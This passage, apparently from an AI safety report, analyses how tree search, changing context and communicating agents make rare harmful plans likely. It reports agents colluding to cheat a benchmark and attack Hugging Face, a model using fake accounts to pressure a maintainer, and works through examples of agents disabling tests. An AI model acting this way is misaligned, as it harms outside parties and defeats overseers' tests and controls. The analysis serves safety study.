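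A later proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), changes the evaluator instead. Its agent receives real rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of $-L$, a very large loss, is also possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent becomes wary of new schemes that might bring that loss. Suppose its usual behaviour earns 0.9 and a new scheme would earn 1 unless it brings the loss. The agent will refuse the scheme if it thinks the chance of the loss is above $0.1/(1+L)$, which is one in 10,000 when $L$ is 999. The optimiser in the earlier theorem exploited the ideal imitator's inability to rule things out in new situations, but here the same inability gives the agent a reason to keep to what it knows.

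## Why tree search reaches outputs that repeated sampling does not

Best-of-N makes an output at most $N$ times more likely than ordinary sampling, because the evaluator chooses only once, among finished plans. The evaluator in a tree search also chooses among unfinished plans, and the effects of these choices multiply. A tree search can need fewer than a thousand proposals to find a plan that would take repeated sampling about $10^{20}$ attempts.

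### Selecting at every step

The simplest kind of tree search builds a plan with $D$ steps one step at a time. At each step, the proposer generates $k$ candidates, the evaluator picks one, and the search discards the rest. The whole search uses $kD$ proposals, which is the number of steps in $k$ complete plans.

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the proposer writes step $t$ of a particular plan $y$ after writing all the steps before it. The search can stay on this plan only if at least one of the $k$ candidates is the plan's next step. That has probability $1-(1-p_t)^k$, which is at most $kp_t$. The evaluator's preferences cannot raise this limit, since it chooses only after the proposer has drawn the candidates. Multiplying over the steps gives

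$$\Pr(\text{search returns } y) \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{D}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right] \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{D} k\,p_t \;=\; k^D\, p(y).$$

The density ratio for tree search can therefore approach $k^D$, while the ratio for best-of-$k$, which generates the same number of steps, cannot exceed $k$. Summing over the plans in a harmful set shows that tree search can multiply the base rate of harm by at most the same factor, $k^D$.

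Suppose a coding agent could disable a test suite in ten routine-looking steps, each with a probability of 0.25 given the steps before it. Ordinary sampling produces the whole sequence about once in a million attempts, and best-of-4 at most about four times in a million. A stepwise search that draws four candidates per step, with an evaluator that always picks the sequence's next step when it is among them, produces the sequence about 2% of the time, using 40 proposals in total. With 16 candidates per step, or 160 proposals, it does so about 90% of the time.

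Longer plans widen the gap. If a plan has 20 steps with a probability of 0.1 each, its total probability is $10^{-20}$. The table assumes an evaluator that always recognises the right step when it appears.

| Candidates per step | Total proposals | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.02% |
| 20 | 400 | 7% |
| 30 | 600 | 42% |
| 44 | 880 | 82% |
| 60 | 1,200 | 96% |

The same 880 proposals would make 44 complete plans, and the chance that any of them is this one is about $4 \times 10^{-19}$. Each extra step multiplies the expected number of complete plans that must be sampled by ten. Stepwise search needs about $\ln(D/\delta)/p$ candidates per step to keep the chance of failure below $\delta$, so the total number of proposals grows only slightly faster than the length of the plan.

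KL divergence grows in the same way. Each selection can add up to $\log k - (k-1)/k$, so the limit for a search of $D$ steps is $D$ times the limit for best-of-$k$. With 44 candidates and 20 steps, the limit is 56 nats, compared with 2.8 for best-of-44.

Many searches keep several partial plans at each step. If the search expands each partial plan only once, this does not change the bound for any one plan, because the plan's next step still has to be among $k$ candidates. Keeping more partial plans requires more proposals, but it makes the search more likely to keep a good plan that has a poor early score.

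### A rare step or a poor evaluator

The gain depends on how a plan's improbability is spread over its steps. Suppose one step of the 20-step plan has a probability of $10^{-9}$ and each of the others still has a probability of 0.1. With 44 candidates per step, the chance of completing the plan falls from 82% to about one in 27 million. The search would need around a billion candidates at the rare step. That is far fewer than the $10^{28}$ whole plans repeated sampling would need, but many more than any ordinary tree search draws. If all the improbability were in a single step, tree search would have no advantage over sampling whole plans.

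A low base rate therefore protects best against a harmful plan when every version of the plan needs at least one step the model almost never proposes, since the search will find whichever version is easiest to reach. The protection also depends on what the designer counts as a step. A rare command is one very improbable step if the proposer writes whole commands, but it may be a series of moderately improbable steps if the search selects after every token.

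The evaluator also has to identify good partial plans. If it picks one of the 44 samples at random at every step, the chance of completing the plan is $10^{-20}$, the same as with ordinary sampling. If it picks at random at only three of the 20 steps and picks the right step whenever it is available at the others, the chance is about one in 1,200. Small errors also compound over the 20 steps, so if the evaluator picks the right candidate 90% of the time when it is available, the search completes the plan 10% of the time.

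A score that works well on finished plans may therefore be of little use for guiding a tree search. A repair that takes five edits may leave the same tests failing until the last edit, so a count of failing tests can't show that the earlier edits are progress. Disabling the tests one at a time, however, lowers the count at every step. A tree search guided by this count could find the plan that disables the tests much more easily than the genuine repair, even if the proposer writes the repair more often.

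### Coverage per step and per answer

Coverage measures how rare a good policy's outputs are under the proposer, and it can also be defined step by step. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a coefficient for each token of the best answer as one divided by the proposer's probability for that token. The coefficient for the whole answer is the product of these. If we treat each step of the 20-step plan as a token, the coefficient is 10 per step and $10^{20}$ for the whole plan.

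Known guarantees for best-of-N depend on the product of the step coefficients, which can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. He and colleagues study beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial answers and extends each one. They prove that the number of samples beam search needs to avoid losing the best answer can instead depend on the largest step coefficient, multiplied by a polynomial in the length.

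In their version, the search chooses which partial answers to keep using the model's own probabilities, estimated from samples. A separate reward model scores only the finished answers. In the plain form of this search, chance draws of very unlikely tokens can crowd out the right partial answer. If each token of the best answer has a coefficient $C$, the search in some cases loses the answer at least half the time unless it draws more than $C^2/16$ samples per partial answer. If the search instead drops any candidate that makes up less than a set share of the samples, the number of samples required grows nearly in proportion to $C$.

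The proof assumes that every prefix of the best answer is more probable, by some margin, than any other text of the same length. Without this condition, there is a model for which a search that keeps a single partial answer discards the best answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. Scoring by the model's own probability therefore finds answers that are already probable under the model. A search needs an evaluator that scores plans highly on some other basis to reach a plan whose steps each have a probability of 0.1 where some alternative has 0.5.

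In simulations with an artificial model that took the right step 80% of the time, best-of-N and majority voting lost accuracy quickly as answers grew longer, while beam search stayed accurate.

The frequency filter also limits how far a search can promote an unlikely plan. If a step has probability $p$, the chance that it makes up at least a share $\beta$ of the samples is at most $p/\beta$, however many samples are drawn. With a 5% filter, a plan of 20 steps, each with probability 0.01, has at most about a $10^{-14}$ chance of surviving. If each step instead has probability 0.1, the bound sets no limit, because $p/\beta$ is greater than 1.

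Even when the search is reliable, judging the finished answers remains difficult. He and colleagues find that the possible loss from the reward model's errors still grows with the coefficient for the whole answer, and prove that this loss is unavoidable on some problems. A search that can greatly raise the probability of a rare good answer can also greatly raise the probability of a rare answer that the reward model scores too highly.

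### A tree search that stays close to the proposer

Some tree searches use no evaluator for partial plans at all. Levin tree search gives each partial plan a cost, equal to its number of steps divided by its probability under the proposer:

$$\text{cost}(s) = \frac{g(s)}{\pi(s)}.$$

Levin tree search always extends the partial plan with the lowest ratio of length to probability, and it stops at the first plan that reaches the goal. The number of partial plans it expands is at most that plan's ratio. For the 20-step plan, this bound is $20/10^{-20}$, or $2 \times 10^{21}$, which is no better than repeated sampling. Building plans in steps therefore does not by itself make improbable plans reachable. The factor of $k^D$ comes from an evaluator that identifies which unfinished plans are worth continuing.

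The bound can support a safety claim, because costs only rise along a path and the search takes partial plans in order of increasing cost. If the tree contains an acceptable solution with a cost of 1,000, the search will stop before it accepts any 20-step harmful plan with a probability below 0.02. But if the tree contains no acceptable solution, the search goes on to less and less probable plans.

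Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, adapted Levin tree search to language models. Since a model cannot list every possible next thought, their version samples up to three at each point, and the guarantee covers only goals in the sampled tree. They compared it with depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, under the same limit on calls to the model. With Llama 3.1 (8B), Levin tree search solved 70.4% of a set of multi-step logic questions, against 49.0% for depth-first search. On array sorting with the same model, both solved 47%. Following the proposer's probabilities can evidently help a search, at least where the proposer gives the solution a reasonable probability.

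### AlphaZero's selection rule

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines a proposer's probabilities with an evaluator's estimates. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree through many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a selection rule down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. A neural network estimates the value of that position, and the search includes the estimate in the running average of every action along the path. After the last simulation, the search recommends the actions with the most visits.

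The selection rule, known as PUCT, picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value found for the action so far, $P(a)$ is its prior probability under the policy network, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries from this position. The constant $c$ sets the strength of exploration. In the version that Frankston and Howard (2026) describe in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, $Q$ starts at zero for every action.

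An action with a low prior may have to wait a long time for its first try. Suppose the search has found one good action and spent nearly all its tries on it. That action's exploration bonus is then close to zero, so its score is about $Q_{\text{best}}$. An untried action with prior $P$ has a score of $Q_0 + cP\sqrt{N}$, where $Q_0$ is its starting value. If $d = Q_{\text{best}} - Q_0$ is the gap between the two values, the search first tries the action when $cP\sqrt{N}$ reaches $d$, which happens at

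$$N \approx \left(\frac{d}{cP}\right)^2.$$

For a gap of 0.5 and $c = 1$, the table compares this wait with the average number of random samples needed to draw the action once.

| Prior | Simulations before the first try | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 25 million | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 250 billion | 1 million |

PUCT takes a hundred times as long to first try an action that is ten times rarer. Until it tries rare actions, it therefore restricts them more than random sampling does. It never rules them out completely, because the bonus of an untried action keeps growing with $N$. Frankston and Howard give the example of two slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Starting from equal priors, the search never stops trying the worse machine, though that machine's share of the tries shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

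For the wait to be long, the search must also have found something better than the starting value. If every action it has tried averages below zero, then $d$ is negative and untried actions look attractive straight away. A low prior then delays an action much less, and mainly determines the order in which untried actions are tried. An agent whose usual methods are all failing would be in this position if its search used the same rule and starting value.

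Frankston and Howard's algorithm drops the adaptive rule and distributes simulations in proportion to the priors. An action with a prior of one in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of getting at least one of 1,000 simulations. If it gets none, the algorithm sets its final probability to exactly zero. Dropping the rule lets the search process many positions together, and it often ran more than 40 times as fast when searching from a single position.

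### How the prior loses its pull

Once the search has tried a rare action and found it good, the prior does little to hold it back. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution to a problem with a KL penalty:

$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi)\right], \qquad \lambda_N \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

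The weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks as simulations accumulate. With $c = 1$ it is about 0.1 after 100 simulations and 0.01 after 10,000, so the search relies more and more on the values it has found and less on the prior. The solution has the form

$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\, P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)},$$

where the number $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose an action has a prior of one in 10,000 and a value 0.5 higher than all the others, and the search has already estimated these values correctly. The solution gives that action about 80% of the probability with $\lambda_N = 0.1$, and 98% with $\lambda_N = 0.01$. The KL penalty commonly used in reinforcement learning, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction, would leave the action with only 1.5% at a weight of 0.1. AlphaZero's penalty is large when the search gives too little probability to actions with a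 high prior, but much smaller when it raises the probability of an action with a low prior.

A low prior thus restricts AlphaZero almost entirely by delaying the first try of an action. Grill and colleagues note that some actions would be tried only after a large number of simulations, and that the algorithm performs much worse when it runs few simulations relative to the number of available actions. Capping the simulations at 10,000 gives real protection against an untried action with a prior of one in a million and a sizeable value gap, but little against an action that the search has already tried and overrated.

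### Trees that expand only sampled actions

AlphaZero can list every legal move, but a language model's next step could be any of an enormous number of strings. Language-model searches therefore usually sample candidate actions from the model, as *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025) describes. If the proposer does not sample an action at a node, the search cannot take that action there, however many more simulations it runs.

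An action with probability $p$ is missing from all $K$ samples with probability $(1-p)^K$. For an action with a probability of one in 10,000 and 50 samples, this is 99.5%. The search cannot choose the missing action at that step, but a second run draws new samples that may include it. The action may also be sampled at another step in the same run. For example, a deletion that the agent did not consider at step three can still appear among the samples at step four.

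In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) tested how much a search loses by considering only a few sampled actions at each position. They used a modified version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment. Go has 362 possible actions on a full-size board, counting the pass. Play improved as the number of samples rose from 15 to 25, 50 and 100, and 50 samples came close to the version that considered every move. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has 18 actions, three samples came close, while two were too few. A search with a good proposer can evidently ignore most of its options and still play well, though each setting was trained only once.

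To keep the exclusions from becoming permanent, the researchers also mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, which let the program sometimes reconsider moves with a low prior. They note that a search could also draw further actions at positions it visits often, which is called progressive widening. Both measures can help a program discover new moves, but they weaken any safety claim that depends on a low prior. For example, if 1% of the probability is spread evenly over 362 moves, no move can have a probability below about one in 36,000.

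*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applied tree search to agents that carry out tasks such as finding and comparing products on copies of real websites. At each page, the model, usually GPT-4o, generated 20 outputs, and the search kept the five most frequent actions. An action with a 1% probability would appear among the 20 outputs only 18% of the time, and even then it might not be one of the five kept. The search also averaged 20 GPT-4o judgements, based on screenshots, of whether the agent had succeeded or was on the way to success.

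With up to five actions per task, search raised GPT-4o's success rate on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks involving images, from 18.9% to 26.4%. On WebArena's 812 tasks, it raised the rate from 15.0% to 19.2%. These are 2024 models, far weaker than current ones, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the scores. The researchers made several such comparisons on a subset of 200 tasks.

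| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| Best of about seven complete attempts | 30% |
| Tree search, GPT-4o judging once | 28.5% |
| Tree search, GPT-4o judging 20 times | 37.0% |
| Tree search, true success signal | 43.5% |

Choosing among complete attempts improved little beyond about seven attempts. Tree search with the same evaluator did better, and it still solved 32.0% of tasks with a smaller search budget that made the computing cost roughly equal. A better evaluator improved results further with the same proposer, as the stepwise analysis would predict. Tree search's advantage was nowhere near a factor of $k^D$, but the model already succeeded fairly often on these tasks, and the tree was at most five steps deep.

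The experiment also shows a risk that the probability of the final output does not reflect. The search tried actions on the website, looked at the results and then reset the site to explore another branch. On a live site, any order the agent places while exploring is real, even if the evaluator later rejects that branch. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an unwanted purchase, a search that tries 100 actions has about a 10% chance of making at least one. Koh and colleagues suggest using a classifier or fixed rules about forbidden pages to block such actions before the search tries them, or exploring in a simulation instead. They consider programming a safer setting, because a search can undo changes to code.

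### Two moves in Go

In March 2016, AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one (Hassabis, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, 2016). Two moves from the match show that a search can promote an action with a low prior but can also overlook one.

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. The prior came from a network trained to predict human moves, which gave this move a very low probability. According to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017), the search must have found a very high value for the move, which outweighed the low prior. Bailey traces that value to another network, which had learned from games that the program played against itself. This second network therefore had information about good play that the proposer lacked.

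In the fourth game, the only one AlphaGo lost, Lee's move 78 was a wedge between the program's stones. A contributor to the Go forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* cited an interview in which Hassabis said that AlphaGo had put the chance of the move below one in 10,000. The contributor concluded that few simulations would have included the move before Lee played it, so AlphaGo would have had little earlier analysis to reuse.

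Popular accounts give move 37 a chance of about one in 10,000 as well. Bailey gives no figure, and the forum contributor was unsure whether the number for move 78 came from the policy network. Neither number is a published measurement of the search, so both are best treated as orders of magnitude. Even if both are right, the search was not equally likely to examine the two moves. Move 37 was one of AlphaGo's own options at the top of the tree, where every simulation starts. Before Lee played move 78, it was a possible reply lower in the tree, and only some simulations reached the position where he could play it.

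The PUCT formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters, although the 2016 program differed from AlphaZero in its details. With a prior of one in 10,000, a value gap of 0.1 and $c = 5$, the search first tries an action at the top of the tree after about 40,000 simulations. If only 1% of simulations reach the position where the action is available, the first try comes after about four million. A search could easily run 40,000 simulations but not four million.

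Bailey found nothing in AlphaGo's published description to suggest that the search evaluates every legal move at least once, and so doubts that move 37 was inevitable. The program could play a move with a very low prior, but it was not guaranteed to find one. The pair also suggests a danger for planning in general. A search can adopt a rare action because its evaluator rates it highly, yet overlook a rare but disastrous response because that response lies deeper in the tree.

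### Whether limited computing keeps a search close to its proposer

Participants in one forum discussion disagreed about how far planning would take an agent from its original policy. One argued that it could not go arbitrarily far, because an agent will run only as many simulations as it needs to perform well. Another replied that a capable agent will keep planning as long as planning improves its results, so more computing power and better models will take it further. They cited AlphaZero, which started from random play and became superhuman. Much of that change came from repeatedly training the network on the results of its searches, so the example doesn't show how far a single search can go.

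The $k^D$ result narrows this disagreement. Limited compute restricts the search strongly if the evaluator can judge only finished plans, because a plan with a probability of $10^{-20}$ is too unlikely to be sampled in practice. If the evaluator can judge each step, 880 proposals may be enough to find such a plan, so the restriction is weak. The dispute is therefore partly about how well future evaluators will judge unfinished plans in areas where a mistake would be dangerous.

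In 2018, an alignment researcher described a plausible but possibly unsafe design as a benchmark that safer systems would have to match in ability. The design trains a policy and a value estimate roughly as AlphaZero does, together with a model that predicts what the system will observe. People score sequences of actions and predicted observations, and a reward model learns to predict their scores. The benchmark assumes that people will judge these sequences well. The system then uses tree search to find sequences that would score highly.

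The researcher argued that optimising this goal faithfully would lead to bad outcomes, because the search looks for plans that appear good to people. Controlling what the sensors show may be an easier way to score highly than improving the world. People may notice such a plan while they can follow the reasons for every action, but once they can judge only the predicted results, the search in effect selects for deceptions they would miss. A deception's low probability under the policy would do little to stop the search from finding it if each part were fairly ordinary and the value estimate rose with progress towards it.

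A later forum proposal applies tree search to a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent talks with a person who gives it a score at the end. The search is meant to maximise that score, and it uses the same model to predict the person's replies. The author hoped that this agent would have a clearer goal than a chatbot trained on human approval, which would make its safety easier to analyse.

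The search uses the language model to compress each message into a string of symbols, with shorter codes for likelier messages, and then searches over the symbols rather than over words. With a binary code, each symbol is a choice between two roughly equally likely halves of the remaining messages. A message with a probability of $10^{-20}$ then takes about 67 choices, and a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 30 of these choices instead of a single very unlikely one. With a perfect evaluator, a search that examined both options at each choice would need about 134 evaluations to find the message.

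With the code, the search no longer has to take a rare step, but evaluation becomes harder because half of all possible messages is not a meaningful partial plan. If the search estimates the value of each half from random completions, a brilliant or disastrous message with a probability of $10^{-20}$ will have almost no effect on the average. The method should make sensible messages easy to find, as intended, but it provides no way to tell which first symbols lead to an extremely unusual one.

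The author acknowledged that they did not know how the language model's properties would affect the agent's goal. One commenter thought that the system would be navigating text and not the real world, but advised against research that amounts to building a powerful agent to see what happens. Another replied that text had been enough to produce impressive and useful models. The idea was also defended on the grounds that it would work best with a small model, because it needs so many samples. Another comment compared it with ordinary training on human feedback, which teaches a model how much improbability to accept at each step to steer the text towards a higher reward.

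### Likely steps and unlikely plans

That comparison leads to an objection to any safety measure that checks steps one at a time, because actions that are each fairly likely can form a plan that is very unlikely as a whole. In a forum discussion of quantilizers, which choose at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution, one participant called this the classic problem with them. Another commenter, writing elsewhere, thought that quantilizing was safe when it produced a slightly lucky imitation of a person, but that repeating it at each step could produce an agent with its own aims that picks human-like actions because they serve those aims.

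Checking each step separately might not reveal the problem with the 20-step plan, because every step has a probability of 0.1, which would not look alarming by itself. The problem is that the search has made the plan about $10^{20}$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. A person or model following that distribution would almost never take this particular series of steps, but the plan's low total probability isn't evidence of a problem either, since almost any long plan is improbable as an exact string.

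A designer could limit that factor for the whole plan. If a 20-step search must not make any plan more than 1,000 times as likely, and the limit is split equally across steps, no step may multiply an action's probability by more than $1000^{1/20}$, or about 1.41. A quantilizer would then have to choose from the top 71% of actions at each step, which is very weak selection. With 100 steps, it would have to choose from the top 93%.

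The participant developing the quantilizer variant suggested another method, which was to plan in approximately independent parts and then correct the result by rejection sampling. The system would have each plan's probability under the trusted distribution, and it would reject plans often enough to remove the excess probability the search had given them. The objector doubted that many planning problems divide into independent parts. Rejection can correct for imperfect divisions, but it becomes inefficient when the search rarely produces the plans the corrected distribution should contain, because the system then discards nearly everything it finds.

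## How context, groups of agents and further training shift the probabilities

The limits on best-of-N and tree search hold for a proposer whose probabilities in each context are fixed. In a working agent, the probabilities keep changing. Every command adds text to the context, other agents may write some of that text, and further training changes the probabilities in all contexts at once. A behaviour with a base rate of one in 10,000 at the start of a task can become common later, even if no evaluator ever prefers it.

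### How a run changes its own context

An agent's scaffold adds the output of every command to the context, so by the twentieth attempt to fix a bug, most of the context is text that did not exist when the designer measured the base rate.

Each addition to the context can make the model more or less likely to alter a test. An error message after a failed repair makes the model less likely to propose the same repair again, which leaves more probability for other proposals, including altering a test. If the agent writes that the expected values look wrong, the model is then continuing a text in which a programmer doubts the tests. Once the agent has marked one test as skipped, the context contains an example of skipping tests. The invented figures below illustrate how the probabilities shift as an agent's honest repairs keep failing.

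| Attempts | What the context contains | Chance of altering a test, per attempt | Chance of having altered one by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | The task and the code | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 6–10 | Also five failures and their error messages | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 11–15 | Also five more failures | 1% | 5% |
| 16–20 | Also the agent's note that the expected values look wrong | 5% | 27% |

An operator who measured the rate in the first row and multiplied it by 20 would expect 0.2%. The ceiling $Np$ is still correct, but it applies to $N$ draws that each have probability $p$. When the context changes, the limit becomes a sum over the contexts $c_t$ that the run reaches:

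$$\Pr(\text{some attempt is in } B) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(B \mid c_t)\,\right].$$

In the example the sum is 31%, close to the true figure of 27%. To use this limit, a designer has to know the rate in late contexts as well as fresh ones.

Stored notes carry the shift into later tasks. If the scaffold saves the agent's note and loads it at the start of the next run, that run may begin with a 5% chance per attempt, or 23% over five attempts. Long runs also use compaction, in which the model summarises its work and the summary replaces the full record. A summary might keep the conclusion that the tests are wrong but drop the error messages needed to check it later.

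Context can also lower the rate, as the strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* did for GPT-5. When agents could resubmit after failures, Zhong and colleagues measured a much smaller rise than the one in the table, though a rate that starts at a third can at most triple.

### How far a context can raise a probability

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and colleagues (2023) proved that, within their framework, if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, some prompts will trigger it. The probability of triggering it increases with the length of the prompt. They conclude that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it cannot protect a model against people who deliberately choose prompts to trigger it.

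The framework treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved source, with a small weight $\alpha$, and a well-behaved one:

$$p = \alpha\, p_{\text{bad}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{good}}.$$

By Bayes' rule, once the context contains a text $c$, the odds that the ill-behaved source is writing are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{p_{\text{bad}}(c)}{p_{\text{good}}(c)}.$$

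Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the ill-behaved source. Twenty such sentences multiply the odds by about a million, giving the ill-behaved source half the weight. After 27 sentences, it has 99%. If training made $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, an attacker would need only ten more sentences to reach the same weights.

The theorem requires the two sources to remain distinguishable however long the text grows, and the ill-behaved one to keep behaving badly after the prompt. A softmax's nonzero probabilities don't guarantee either condition. For example, a model could write a harmful sentence with a probability of one in a billion at every point, whatever came before. The behaviour would be in its support, but no prompt could make it more likely. Real language models do respond to context, and Wolf and colleagues point to jailbreaks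 in which users lead a chatbot to play a malicious persona. But whether a two-part mixture describes a given model and behaviour is an empirical question. The theorem also establishes only that such prompts exist, not how often ordinary error messages resemble them.

The same mixture puts a limit on what an agent can do to itself. If the model samples the text $c$ from its own distribution, the average weight on the ill-behaved source afterwards is

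$$\sum_c p(c)\, \frac{\alpha\, p_{\text{bad}}(c)}{p(c)} = \alpha,$$

exactly what it was before. Some texts raise the weight a great deal, but the model writes them rarely enough to balance the rest. By a standard inequality, the chance that the weight ever reaches one half is at most $2\alpha$, or two in a million here. A reliable rise therefore needs text that the model would not have predicted. A user or an attacker's web page can supply it, and so can a tool whose results surprise the model, such as twenty failures in a row on a bug that the model expected to fix. An evaluator that picks among the model's outputs has the same effect, because the chosen text is no longer an ordinary sample.

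### Systems built from acceptable models

In the forum essay *Aligned foundation models don't imply aligned systems*, written when GPT-4 was new, the pseudonymous Max H argues that calling a model "aligned" is usually a type error, because alignment is a property of whole systems. The simplest system built on a language model generates one token. A slightly larger one feeds each token back into the model until the reply is complete, and people usually have this system in mind when they judge whether a model behaves well. But developers also put the same model in loops with internet access and tools. Max H thought that training on human feedback might make it easier to build good systems from a model and harder to build bad ones, but saw no reason to assume it would.

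Max H had earlier sketched a system to make the point, one that controls a web browser and searches a tree of possible futures. One component predicts the world after each action, another scores the predicted worlds, and a third uses the current state and the scoring rule to propose a few promising actions. People could understand each component fully and find nothing wrong with it. With weak components, the system might do useful work safely. But a better predictor, more computing time or a badly chosen scoring rule could suddenly make it much better at reaching outcomes that nobody wanted. Max H added that one developer could write the code that joins the components.

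The third component in this design is a proposer, and its context includes the scoring rule. A model that rarely suggests deceiving customers when a shopkeeper asks for advice may suggest it more often when a program prompts it for the actions that would bring in the most revenue. If so, the evaluator affects the search twice, first by changing what the model proposes and then by choosing among the proposals.

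One reply to the essay was that it relied on models that did not yet pursue goals. If developers used reinforcement learning to train models directly on goals, the models themselves could be dangerous, and making them safe would matter again. Developers have since widely adopted such training, which makes this reply stronger.

Another commenter compared the system to a company that acts against its customers even though every employee means well. The commenter's example was a gym chain with a maddening phone menu for cancelling a membership. Such a menu can develop without anyone planning it, because staff add options to shorten calls, the company tests different versions, and it tends to undo changes that are followed by more cancellations. Max H accepted the comparison up to a point but thought an executive who wanted a confusing menu could design one at least as effectively. The commenter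 replied that, in complicated settings, trying many things and keeping what works usually beats careful planning.

Which of them is right about executives matters little for a language-model search. The gym's menu resembles the 20-step plan in which every step had a probability of 0.1. Each change is ordinary, and the harm comes from the measure used to decide which changes to keep.

"Type error" still seems too strong, because the model's own rates appear in the sum above. If a model almost never takes a recognisably harmful step in any context the scaffold produces, the system will almost never take one either. This protects against harms that require at least one such step, but not against harms the system builds from steps that are each acceptable in context.

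### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

Samples can also change each other's contexts. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent must retrieve hidden data by exploiting a specified flaw in a program. It launched tens of thousands of agents, using several models, and meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR evaluates AI systems, and it worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

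Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the search for a way to cheat usually began with agents assigned those tasks. One agent set up a message board on shared infrastructure, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

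Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answers. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work derived from this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

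The formula $1-(1-p)^N$ assumes that the samples are independent, and these were not. An invented calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose one agent in 100,000 would set up such a board by itself, and an operator launches 30,000 agents. The chance that at least one does so is 26%. If 700 agents then join an attack, each agent's overall chance of taking part is

$$0.26 \times \frac{700}{30{,}000} \approx 0.6\%,$$

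which is 600 times the rate at which a lone agent would start the board. The average number of attackers is about 180, but no actual run looks like that. About three times in four nobody attacks, and otherwise 700 agents do. The ceiling $Np$ remains valid with $p = 0.6\%$, but a test of isolated agents would not have revealed that figure.

For the same reason, 700 out of 1,200 is not an estimate of how often such an agent would choose to attack. Many of the 700 had read the same messages, so the total is closer to one event than to 700 separate decisions. Reading the board did not determine what every agent did, though. METR's findings also appeared on a forum as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, and readers there pointed out one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed away, and another that helped with the attack but vetoed a plan to deceive people.

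The investigation could not measure how much the board contributed. METR would have had to run the same agents on the same tasks without it, and had no access to the internal model that did most of the work. Its transcripts covered only agents that had used the board, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for all the tens of thousands of agents launched. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warned that these agents were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of the record.

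During tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) the same month, agents in separate sessions also found each other through the code-sharing site GitHub, exchanged credentials and left each other instructions, The Record reported. An operator who wants to treat samples as independent therefore has to prevent the agents producing them from communicating and from sharing stored notes or files that any of them can change.

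### Replaying an attack with different facts

Those tests also led to an experiment on context. UK AISI had given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into, with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

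During the run, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. The researchers compacted the transcript into a summary and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program generated fake results for its commands so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model about the same situation.

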